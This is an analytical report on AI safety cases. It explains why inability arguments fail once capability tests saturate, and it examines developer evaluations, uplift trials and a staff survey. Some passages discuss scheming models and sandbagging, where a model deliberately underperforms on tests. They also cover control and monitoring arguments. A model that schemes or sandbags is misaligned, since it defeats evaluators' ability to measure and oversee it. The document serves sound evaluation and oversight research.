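# Justifying the safety of an AI model when tests can no longer show that it lacks a dangerous capability

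## What an inability argument claims and when it stops working

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Testers check whether the model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it could automate AI research. For several years models did badly on these tests, and developers argued that the models were safe to release because they could not do these dangerous things. Many models now do well. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, but it means developers can no longer use this argument, so the people who build or approve a release need another reason to consider the model safe.

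Such a justification is written up as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety assurance once meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine their own systems as a whole. A safety case makes the company responsible for that examination, and a reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The case has to state its scope (who may use the system, and how) and its objective, such as keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people below one in ten million. It must then argue that the system meets the objective and give evidence for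 each step. Some engineers think the practice breeds false confidence, since a good safety case is hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, though most practitioners believe they are.

### Four families of argument

Much of the vocabulary for AI safety cases comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024). The paper sorts the possible arguments into four families and illustrates each with a reason to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. In a control argument, the robber is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument, the robber is not inclined to steal. In a deference argument, the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety, and the owner has good reason to believe them.

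An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that even if the model might cause one when left alone, restrictions such as monitoring or isolation from the internet prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that even if the model could do serious harm as deployed, it is safe because it reliably behaves well. A deference argument relies on the word of an AI adviser whose judgement people have found to be at least as good as their own.

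To address misuse, developers now mostly offer a safeguards argument, which claims that a capable model is safe because refusals, filters, monitoring and response stop its misuse. This argument draws on two of the 2024 families of argument, since filters and monitoring are forms of control, while trained refusal falls under trustworthiness.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to work through the families of arguments in order as models grew stronger, starting with inability. In 2024, they wrote that existing systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any environment they might plausibly end up in. That assessment is now dated, but inability arguments still have the same structure.

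### The premises

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because it could not cause the harm even with every restriction removed. Slightly condensed from Clymer and colleagues, it needs five premises:

1. The testers have identified the strategies by which a person using the model, or the model on its own, could cause the harm.
2. For each strategy there is a proxy task that any model able to carry out the strategy could also do.
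3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after serious attempts to draw the ability out of it.
4. The model will not gain the ability later, whether from further training, better tools or what it learns in use.
5. The testers are about as inventive as the people who would misuse the model.

To test for a harmful strategy, a developer has to turn it into a threat model, which states who might cause the harm, how, and with what help from the model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for cyberattacks, and each of its threat models combines an actor, a method of attack and a target. In the main example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to rule out uplift, which is how much more likely or able a person is to cause a given harm with the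 model than without it. The template measures uplift by sorting attackers into tiers. The model provides uplift if it lets the non-expert perform like a "cybersecurity apprentice", one tier up.

Nobody can test every pairing of attacker and target, so Goemans and colleagues have the developer test at least the threat models that require the least sophisticated abilities. A model that fails at these is unlikely to succeed at the rest.

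A proxy task is an exercise that testers can run safely and where performance tracks the dangerous capability. The cyber template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target system, because a computer can mark them. To decide what score matters, evaluators would ideally give the same exercises to non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search to help them. A proxy task becomes a rule-out test when testers treat a low enough score as showing that the dangerous capability is absent.

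Let H stand for "the model can carry out the harmful strategy" and T for "the model can do the proxy task". The second premise is that if H is true, then T is true. The third is that T is false. It follows that H is false. The rest of a safety case of this kind serves to make those two premises believable, and each can fail in a different way.

The link from H to T fails if a model can cause the harm without doing the task. Google DeepMind met this objection to its 2025 inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which concerned scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests showed Gemini fell short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the views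 of six outside reviewers, who pointed to two accidents. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment. Neither required stealth. Because they were accidents, they are weak evidence of how a schemer would behave, but they show that access to the right system and a lapse in ordinary checks can be enough, and a model with bad aims might have both.

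The reviewers also noted that nine of the eleven situational awareness tests the model failed required the same trick, noticing that the task was impossible without editing a configuration file. They therefore counted the eleven as about three distinct tests, and judged the results to be only weak evidence that the model lacked the awareness that would matter in deployment.

The third premise depends on how hard testers try to draw out the capability, and a finding of inability based on a few hours of prompting is very weak evidence. Clymer and colleagues wanted testers to fine-tune the model (train it further) on human demonstrations of the task before concluding that it could not do the task. Goemans and colleagues add tools, better prompts and software that lets the model work through many steps. They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

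Premises four and five concern what people outside the developer's testing team might do. A hostile state may have a private database of vulnerabilities to train the model on, and outsiders may find a better way of using the model six months after release. Developers cannot show that none of this will happen, but they can demonstrate a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the task. A moderate, unexpected improvement would then still leave it short of the dangerous capability.

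### What made the argument attractive

If the premises of an inability argument hold, its conclusion is unusually robust. Clymer and colleagues require the argument to hold even if the developer removes every restriction and publishes the model for anyone to download, so it does not matter what users try. Someone who steals the model's weights (its numerical parameters) gains nothing dangerous. Outside reviewers also do not have to believe that the developer's filters work or that its staff respond to alarms at any hour. A control argument offers none of these advantages and requires the weights to be secure. The inability argument was also practical, because developers already had tests they could run before release.

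In practice, an inability argument is not fully independent of the developer. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, observe that testers may outperform attackers only because they have privileges attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. A safety case that relies on that advantage no longer holds if the weights are stolen. Nobody can write proxy tasks for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues requires the developer to monitor for novel attacks, revise the case when one appears and have a procedure for taking the model offline. These measures could not recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. So the claim that inability survives theft and requires no trust in the developer is true of models far below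 the danger threshold, and progressively less true of models closer to it.

### The premise that saturation removes

In an invented example, a developer worries that its model could coach a complete novice through counterfeiting a banknote. It writes an exam of 200 questions on paper, inks and printing, on which trained printers average 70 per cent. Any model able to coach a counterfeiter would surely know most of this material, so the developer decides that a score below 40 per cent rules the capability out. The current model scores 22 per cent, even after fine-tuning on printing manuals, so the developer writes its safety case and releases the model. A year later the successor scores 91 per cent, and the exam can no longer be used to rule the capability out.

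The strategy is still the right one to worry about, the exam still covers things a competent coach would have to know, the testers are as skilled as before, and what outsiders might later add has not changed. Only the third premise is now false, because the model no longer fails the exam. A model that could coach counterfeiters would pass, but passing does not show whether a model could coach them. The new model may be an excellent counterfeiting coach, or it may know a lot about ink but be unable to help someone whose press keeps smearing.

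This is saturation, the point at which models score so high on a test that it no longer gives evidence that they lack the capability. The word ordinarily refers to models reaching the maximum possible score, as in Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. For a safety case, the problem starts well before that. Once a model scored above 40 out of 100 on the printing exam, the exam could no longer be used to rule out the capability.

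The natural response is to set a harder test. Suppose the developer now shows the model photographs of spoiled sheets and asks what went wrong, and the model does poorly. The third premise holds again, but the second is now weaker. It was almost self-evident that a counterfeiting coach must know about ink, but it is less clear that a coach must be able to diagnose a spoiled sheet from a photograph, because a patient novice with a few basic tips might succeed by trial and error. A rule-out test works when it is clearly easier than causing the harm. Each time testers make the task harder to keep ahead of the models, they bring it closer to the difficulty of causing the harm, and if it ever becomes harder than that, failing it no longer shows that the model can't cause the harm.

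### Why a pass is weak evidence of danger

Luca Righetti's essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) described the same pattern in biology. Models had begun to score among the top one per cent of Biology Olympiad contestants. Sceptics replied that this was textbook recall, so the UK government's AI Safety Institute commissioned questions that a web search could not answer, and models matched doctoral students on those. But these questions still tested only knowledge. Laboratory work also requires fixing procedures that have gone wrong, and at the time models were much worse at this than researchers. Righetti suggested that perhaps little would follow if the next model passed that test too, because a layperson might not know what to ask or might lack the practical skill to carry out good advice. On this account, a model that fails is probably safe, but passing does not settle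 whether a model is dangerous.

A reader replying to the essay thought this too comforting. Plenty of people have worked in a laboratory for a month, and some could be paid to teach the basic manual skills, so the barrier beyond the knowledge tests may be small. Passing those tests still does not establish that a model is dangerous, but the objection affects how much a pass should concern a cautious reader. That depends on how much of the difficulty of the real task lies outside the test. Less of it does in computer security, where a model that exploits a vulnerability in a test has performed the act itself, though not against a real, defended target.

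Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success proves conclusively that a model has the tested ability, while a failure shows little, because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have drawn out everything the model can do. They cite a security test on which one model's success rate rose from 5 to 71 per cent when researchers gave it better supporting software. Their argument concerns the step from an observed score to a real ability, whereas Righetti treats failure as the informative result in a different step, from the task to the harm. An inability argument has to make both steps, from a poor score to a real inability at the task and from there to an inability to do harm, so the weakness that Barnett and Thiergart describe affects it even while models are still failing the tests.

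### Ruled out, not ruled out, demonstrated

A developer can be in one of three positions after testing. If all five premises hold with some margin, the developer can rule out the dangerous capability. If someone has shown that the model gives the relevant people the relevant uplift, the capability has been demonstrated. The third position is the wide range between these two, where the tests no longer rule out the capability but nothing has established that the model has it.

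Anthropic moved from the first position to the middle one in 2025. Its policy requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), at certain capability thresholds. The company had determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them. In May 2025 it applied them to its next major model, Claude Opus 4, without having determined whether the model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's accompanying report, the model's clearly better test results meant that the company "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard. The policy already required the stronger protections both for a model that reached the threshold and for one that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it.

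In February 2026, when explaining a rewrite of its policy, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high. It had also supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

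Other fields show the same drift. In the same month, Anthropic still held that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, but said it was increasingly difficult to rule the threshold out with confidence. According to the evaluation organisation METR, the judgement by then rested mainly on a survey of the company's own staff. Later in 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the document a developer releases alongside a model, for Mythos 5.1. In it, the company reported a score inside the range it associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The score came from a version of the model trained without refusals, on a test that relied on simulation and appeared saturated. The result rules out a claim of inability, but does not establish that the model can manipulate actual people at the level the threshold describes.

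Demonstrating uplift, in biology at least, would take something like the trial Righetti imagined. Non-experts would each get $50,000, a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage and about three months to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. The second group is essential because uplift is the difference the model makes. If both groups mostly succeeded, the result would be alarming, but the model would not be the cause. Righetti worried that as early as 2025 or 2026, models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too flimsy to justify expensive precautions. Anthropic's account of its position in biology comes close to that forecast, except that the company did not wait for proof before taking precautions.

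### An end its authors expected

The people who developed the inability argument expected it to stop working as models became more capable. Clymer and colleagues gave it their highest rating for the strength of assurance it could provide and their lowest for scalability. They reasoned that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would likely have some of the dangerous abilities on their list. Buhl and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that inability arguments were unlikely to remain the main focus of safety cases in the long run, because models would eventually cross the thresholds if progress continued. They added that the alternatives had no well-established methods, and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers had to rely on them.

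Early in 2025 Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who works on control arguments, told the publication Transformer that inability arguments would fail within a year. That was about right for biology. In the same article, Lawrence Chan of METR said the claim would become that the model cannot do dangerous things given how closely its developer is watching. Chan said the field was "not at all" ready to support such a claim.

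The UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, described a more gradual decline in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which introduced the cyber template it had helped to write. It expected confidence in the argument to fall as scores approach the threshold, well before any model crosses it, because any doubt about the tests or the threshold matters more when the margin is small. The institute also expected safety cases to keep using inability arguments. A developer that relies on safeguards against human misuse still has to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally, and for that it needs tests the model fails.

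## Checking whether tests can still rule a capability out

A developer needs to replace the inability argument only if it has failed, so the first task is to establish whether tests rule the capability out, fail to rule it out, or demonstrate it. Anthropic organises its testing along these lines. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests, which aim to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Rule-in tests set a higher bar and usually involve human participants, which makes them much harder to run, so most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. For one pair of virology tasks in the card, a score below 50 per cent rules the capability out, a score above 80 per cent rules it in, and a score in between calls for further evaluation.

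### How many failures it takes

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, evaluate the claim "the model cannot do this" with a one-sided hypothesis test. A tester picks a success rate high enough to matter, runs a number of independent trials and counts the successes. If the count would be surprisingly low for a model at or above that rate, the tester may conclude that the true rate is lower. The test is one-sided because the only mistake that undermines the safety case is calling a capability absent when it is present.

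The simplest record has no successes. A model that succeeds with probability p on each trial will fail all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest success rate compatible with the record is the p that makes this expression equal 0.05, which is about 3/n unless n is small. So 300 straight failures exclude only success rates above 1 per cent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the 3/n rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gives 299 as the exact number of straight failures needed for the 1 per cent bound. A single success in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

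Whether a 1 per cent success rate is low enough depends on the harm. Someone who can try a hundred times, and can tell which attempt worked, would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Much of hacking fits this description because attempts take little effort, but laboratory work fits it less well because a failed attempt can take days. Ruling out a success rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 consecutive failures.

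The minimum number of trials is often too few in practice. A model with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent is below the 1 per cent threshold, but it would fail all 300 trials only 22 per cent of the time, so the tester would usually be unable to show that it is below the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive curves for choosing a better number. They also describe a sequential test, in which the tester checks the results along the way and stops once they are decisive. When the capability is absent, this test takes up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average.

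Testing many capabilities at once requires even more trials. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the allowed chance of error by the number of capabilities, so a tester checking ten capabilities needs to see the model fail about 530 times in a row on each to rule out a 1 per cent success rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little data to support the accompanying policy claims.

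All this assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty attempts at each of ten problems are not 300 independent trials, because a model that doesn't know how to solve a problem will fail it thirty times. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) notes that the company's confidence intervals capture the variation between attempts at the same problem but not all of the variation between problems, so they can be too narrow, especially when the success rate is near zero. In Google DeepMind's scheming case, outside reviewers counted the eleven failed tests as about three. If the tests were random draws from some larger set, eleven failures would leave an upper bound of 24 per cent on the model's success rate, while three would leave an upper bound of 63 per cent. The problem is worse if a model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, because all its failures then have the same cause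 and running more trials adds little evidence.

### From the tested tasks to the harm

However many trials testers run, the bound applies only to tasks drawn from the same set as those in the test, a limit that Barnett and Thiergart point out for statistical predictions of this kind. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example. Nobody can check directly whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but testers can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. The 3/n rule limits the success rate on the exam, but adding questions cannot show that every model able to help with the weapon would also help the amateur pass.

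Kaur suggests measuring how much a test result should change a reader's mind by comparing how probable the result would be if the model were dangerous with how probable it would be if the model were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 per cent of models able to coach a novice weapon-maker would pass an exam, along with half of the models unable to do so. Failing the exam would then cut the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of fifty, while passing would only about double them. If nearly all harmless models also pass, a pass barely changes the odds.

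The same reasoning favours a few well-chosen tasks over a long list of prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a procedure draws out the harm from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failure to draw out the harm is then as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results on a benchmark where the harm would appear once in a thousand prompts. Nobody has measured these rates for the biology tests that developers use. For those tests, experts have judged how the task relates to the harm.

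### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon of mass destruction. Its most direct test for biology was a trial that gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

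Anthropic had worked out beforehand that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. The controls averaged 25 per cent and the participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic concluded that this was too close to the 2.8 threshold to rule the capability out, even though every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

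The arithmetic supports that decision. If the controls had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the uplift would have been over 2.8. Anthropic reports each of the two averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points. If that is a standard deviation, a rough 95 per cent interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, and the 2.8 threshold is well inside it. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model with a measured uplift of 1.70, gives an upper end of about 2.5. Anthropic did rule the capability out for that model, though the trial used an early version that was probably weaker.

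The critical failures also give limited reassurance. With no successes among eight to ten people, the true rate of plans without a critical failure could be as high as 26 to 31 per cent. The participants had only two days, whereas a real attacker could spend months finding the mistakes. On the other hand, the exercise tested planning on paper, and Anthropic considered such trials much less demanding than real-world conditions, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. It kept a similar threshold anyway, to be cautious.

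Since the controls averaged 25 per cent, even perfect plans from everyone else would have been only a fourfold uplift, short of the fivefold threshold. The trial could therefore rule the capability out or leave the question open, but it could not show by that measure that the model had the capability.

The other evidence was mixed. Claude Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one of the virology tasks with the 50 and 80 per cent thresholds, and 72 per cent on the other. Expert testers reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. An image-based virology exam could no longer rule the capability out, because the previous model had already beaten the human experts' average of 22.1 per cent. The only clearly low result was on a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, where the model beat experts on 17, against a threshold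 of 27.

If every dangerous model would have reached 27, that one result would have been enough to rule the capability out, whatever the other tests showed. Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable and did not rely on the result. It is also hard to see why a model would need to outdo experts on four out of five questions to coach someone.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tried before, and that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating Claude Opus 4 when it released the model under the stronger protections. The measured uplift was about 10% below the threshold, which left little of the safety margin that Clymer and colleagues wanted to allow for improvements after release.

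### Old results for a new model

Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6. In the biology table of its *Risk Report* (2026), that model's entries for the planning trial and the expert testing are Claude Opus 4 results, labelled as such. The newer evidence came from automated tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91 per cent on one of the virology tasks and 48 per cent on the image-based exam, and beat the human baseline on all four parts of a general laboratory benchmark.

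The company's reason was cost. Since the launch of Claude Opus 4, it has required the stronger protections for any model of similar or greater general ability, which it can check with automated tests. It reserves the expensive trials for weaker models, where the result could change which protections apply. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it means nobody measured how much more a person could do with Claude Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor. A reader who took the 2.53 in the table for a current figure would be badly misled. Anthropic reports significant uncertainty about the risk from Claude Opus 4 and later models. It does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous work.

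### OpenAI's precautionary rating

OpenAI reached a similar position two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run code, as "High" in biology and chemistry. Under its policy, that rating applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the rating and the safeguards that come with it as a precaution. It did the same for GPT-5 the following month and explained the decision in nearly identical words.

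OpenAI's test results were as mixed as Anthropic's. Every model it compared, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40 per cent on virology troubleshooting, but all of them scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. Seven invited specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that would not refuse requests. They saw large benefits for graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but thought that inexperienced users would still lack practical skills and judgement. The model also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

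Anthropic's reasoning rested on a measurement close to a threshold, whereas OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that several improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model over the threshold. OpenAI's reasoning addresses a weakness in ordinary testing practice. If a developer compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, every improvement can look too small to matter, and no release ever triggers a change. It is safer to compare each new model with the last one that the developer could show was comfortably below the threshold.

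However, OpenAI's decision was harder to check than to make. The results in the card would have been the same if the company had chosen the lower rating, and an outside reviewer could not have derived the rating from the scores. That is tolerable for a precaution, but it would be a serious defect in a claim that a capability is absent.

### The laboratory trial

Planning exercises and exams leave out the physical work, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Luca Righetti, whose 2024 essay had imagined such an experiment, was one of the senior authors. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly chose 77 to have access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025,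 everyone worked in a real laboratory without instruction, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that screen for dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible both with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter and with AI multiplying them by about 2.6.

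The secondary results suggest some benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and did better at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

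One reading is that the benchmarks had exaggerated the danger. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results. The median guess was that 12 per cent of participants would succeed with the internet and 27 per cent with AI. Virologists were further off than forecasters with accurate track records. After seeing the results, the group lowered its median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The upper limit of 2.62 is also below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set for its planning trial, and Claude Opus 4 was among the models the participants used.

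That last comparison should not carry much weight. Anthropic measured uplift against the tools of 2023, while the trial's control group had the internet of 2025. The trial also measured how much help ordinary beginners got from the models, and many got little. Two in five never uploaded a photograph to the model, nobody could study the tasks outside the sessions, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker would presumably try harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

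The other reading is that the trial could not have settled the question. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes in either group, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds, so the null result is poor evidence that AI had no effect. The study also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. These steps could make the real task harder, but a model might help with either of them.

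The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and that they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The low end of that interval is almost the same as the high end of the laboratory trial's. The most likely explanation is that the models are good at written problems but were poor at helping with hands-on work in 2025. If so, the laboratory result is the better guide to what novices could do that summer, but it will soon be out of date as models improve at reading images and checking their own instructions.

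The trial was already becoming outdated before it finished. Four new frontier models appeared while it was running, according to one of its authors in an account published by METR (2026). The author wants further trials about every six months, to check the quick tests that developers run in between. This trial cost a manageable $1.9 million, but four people spent more than a year on it. The proposal also works only when a developer can tighten restrictions on a model after release. It wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because a bad result six months later would come too late to restrict access.

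This is the background to the "zone of ambiguity" between low and high risk that Anthropic described in February 2026. The company had hoped that crossing a fixed threshold would be a clear event that it could use to persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, as Anthropic explains, its uncertainty made a weak case to outsiders. The company could justify taking extra precautions itself because it did not know, but it could not show anyone else that the danger had arrived.

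### A procedure, and the signs of failure

Someone deciding whether a rule-out claim still holds can work through the following steps.

1. Before testing, write down the threat model, the success rate or uplift that would matter, and the score at which the claim fails.
2. For each proxy task, ask whether a person could cause the harm with a model that fails it. Drop the task if the answer is plausibly yes.
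3. Test a version of the model that does not refuse, with the tools and training that a capable attacker could add.
4. Count independent tasks rather than attempts, and work out the upper end of the range that the results allow.
5. Compare that upper end with the line. Leave room for improvements after release, and look at the drift since the last model that was clearly below it.
6. Call the capability ruled out only if the upper end stays below the line with that room to spare. Call it demonstrated if relevant people, in realistic conditions, gained at least the uplift that matters. Otherwise it is not ruled out, and the safety case needs another argument.

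A reviewer who sees only the finished document can look for signs of a skipped step. The most common is a strong score followed by a reassuring conclusion, with no argument connecting the two. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this, particularly on biology and hacking, and adds that the companies do too little to draw out what their models can do. It also helps to ask the developer what score would have led to the opposite conclusion.

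Another sign that tests can no longer rule a capability out is that the developer moves the threshold after seeing the results, or replaces a saturated test with a harder one without arguing that a dangerous model would have to pass it. The same suspicion should apply when a safety case relies on results from an older model or on something the tests don't measure, such as the need for manual skill. Manual skill may well be a real barrier, but the developer then needs evidence about that barrier, because the test scores no longer support the claim.

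Sometimes a model scores above the threshold for ruling out a capability, and the developer still concludes that the model lacks it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of AI research tasks, above Anthropic's rule-out threshold of 0.6. Anthropic still judged the model to be well short of automating AI research, partly based on a survey of its staff.

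## Relying on expert judgement once the tests are saturated

Anthropic supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research mainly with the opinions of staff who used the model, along with indirect signs such as the pace of progress. This is the fallback that changes the safety case least once tests have saturated, because the developer still argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability. But outsiders cannot rerun an opinion as they can a test, so a reviewer has to judge how reliable the opinion is.

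### The February 2026 decision

Anthropic wanted to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate research and development in important fields. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields, and compared the model with an entry-level researcher at the company. The model was at or near saturation on most tasks in one internal test suite, which involves improving machine-learning code and training small models. It narrowly exceeded the rule-out threshold on another suite, which consists partly of scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. That suite's designer had set the threshold by judgement, so even the test relied partly on opinion.

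Two other sources of evidence remained. Anthropic tracked how quickly its models were improving, and its best estimate, made with low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. It also surveyed 16 technical staff, mainly asking whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software.

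Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. Staff said that the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself, did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities, and was poor at revising a plan when new information came in. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", and gave the same rating to the absolute risk, meaning the risk if all developers had similar models and practices.

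Daily users see failures no benchmark covers, and a model that loses track of a week-long project is a poor substitute for a researcher. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under the existing protections and considered other companies' procedures worse, but he thought Anthropic's system for making such decisions had broken down.

### METR's review of the survey

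The most detailed criticism came from METR, which had access to the questions and to some unpublished evidence. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 respondents had not initially chosen the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five and said afterwards that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

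One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something else, but Anthropic's published summary counted this as a no. The accurate result after follow-up was that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not say. METR called this a significant issue in its original review, then removed that criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

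Checking whether respondents understood a question is reasonable, but Anthropic checked only those whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could move the result only towards lower risk. Someone who had answered "unlikely" because they misread the question would not have been prompted to reconsider. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure on respondents.

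The survey's wording was slanted in the same direction. The title included the safety level at issue, staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the framing, the follow-up and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned about the answer options, because the lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

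### Why the answers cannot add up to "very low"

If everyone in one group of 16 employees thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the model could replace a researcher, and everyone in another group of 16 thought the chance was 45 per cent, both groups would give the same 16 answers. The survey therefore provides no evidence about which group Anthropic has, and surveying 1,600 people with the same options would not help.

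The 16 people are judging the same event, so if each of them thinks the chance is 45 per cent, their combined view is still 45 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities would be right for 16 independent events that all had to happen. If each of those events had a probability of 0.5, the result would be about one in 65,000.

The missing response widens the range slightly, since the average would be about 53 per cent if 15 people were just under 50 per cent and the sixteenth was at 100. The initial answers are more of a problem for Anthropic. If the five people who were contacted had meant 50 per cent or more, the average would have been at least 15.6 per cent, even if the other eleven considered the event impossible. So the follow-up conversations had a large effect on the result, and the published evidence for them is a one-sentence explanation.

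Anthropic used "very low" to describe the risk of a catastrophe, which is smaller than the chance that the model has the capability. If a model with the capability had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, a 50 per cent chance that the model had the capability would mean a risk of only one in 2,000. But Anthropic did not estimate how likely a model with the capability would be to lead to catastrophe. It attributed the very low risk to the model's limited capabilities, for which the survey was the main evidence.

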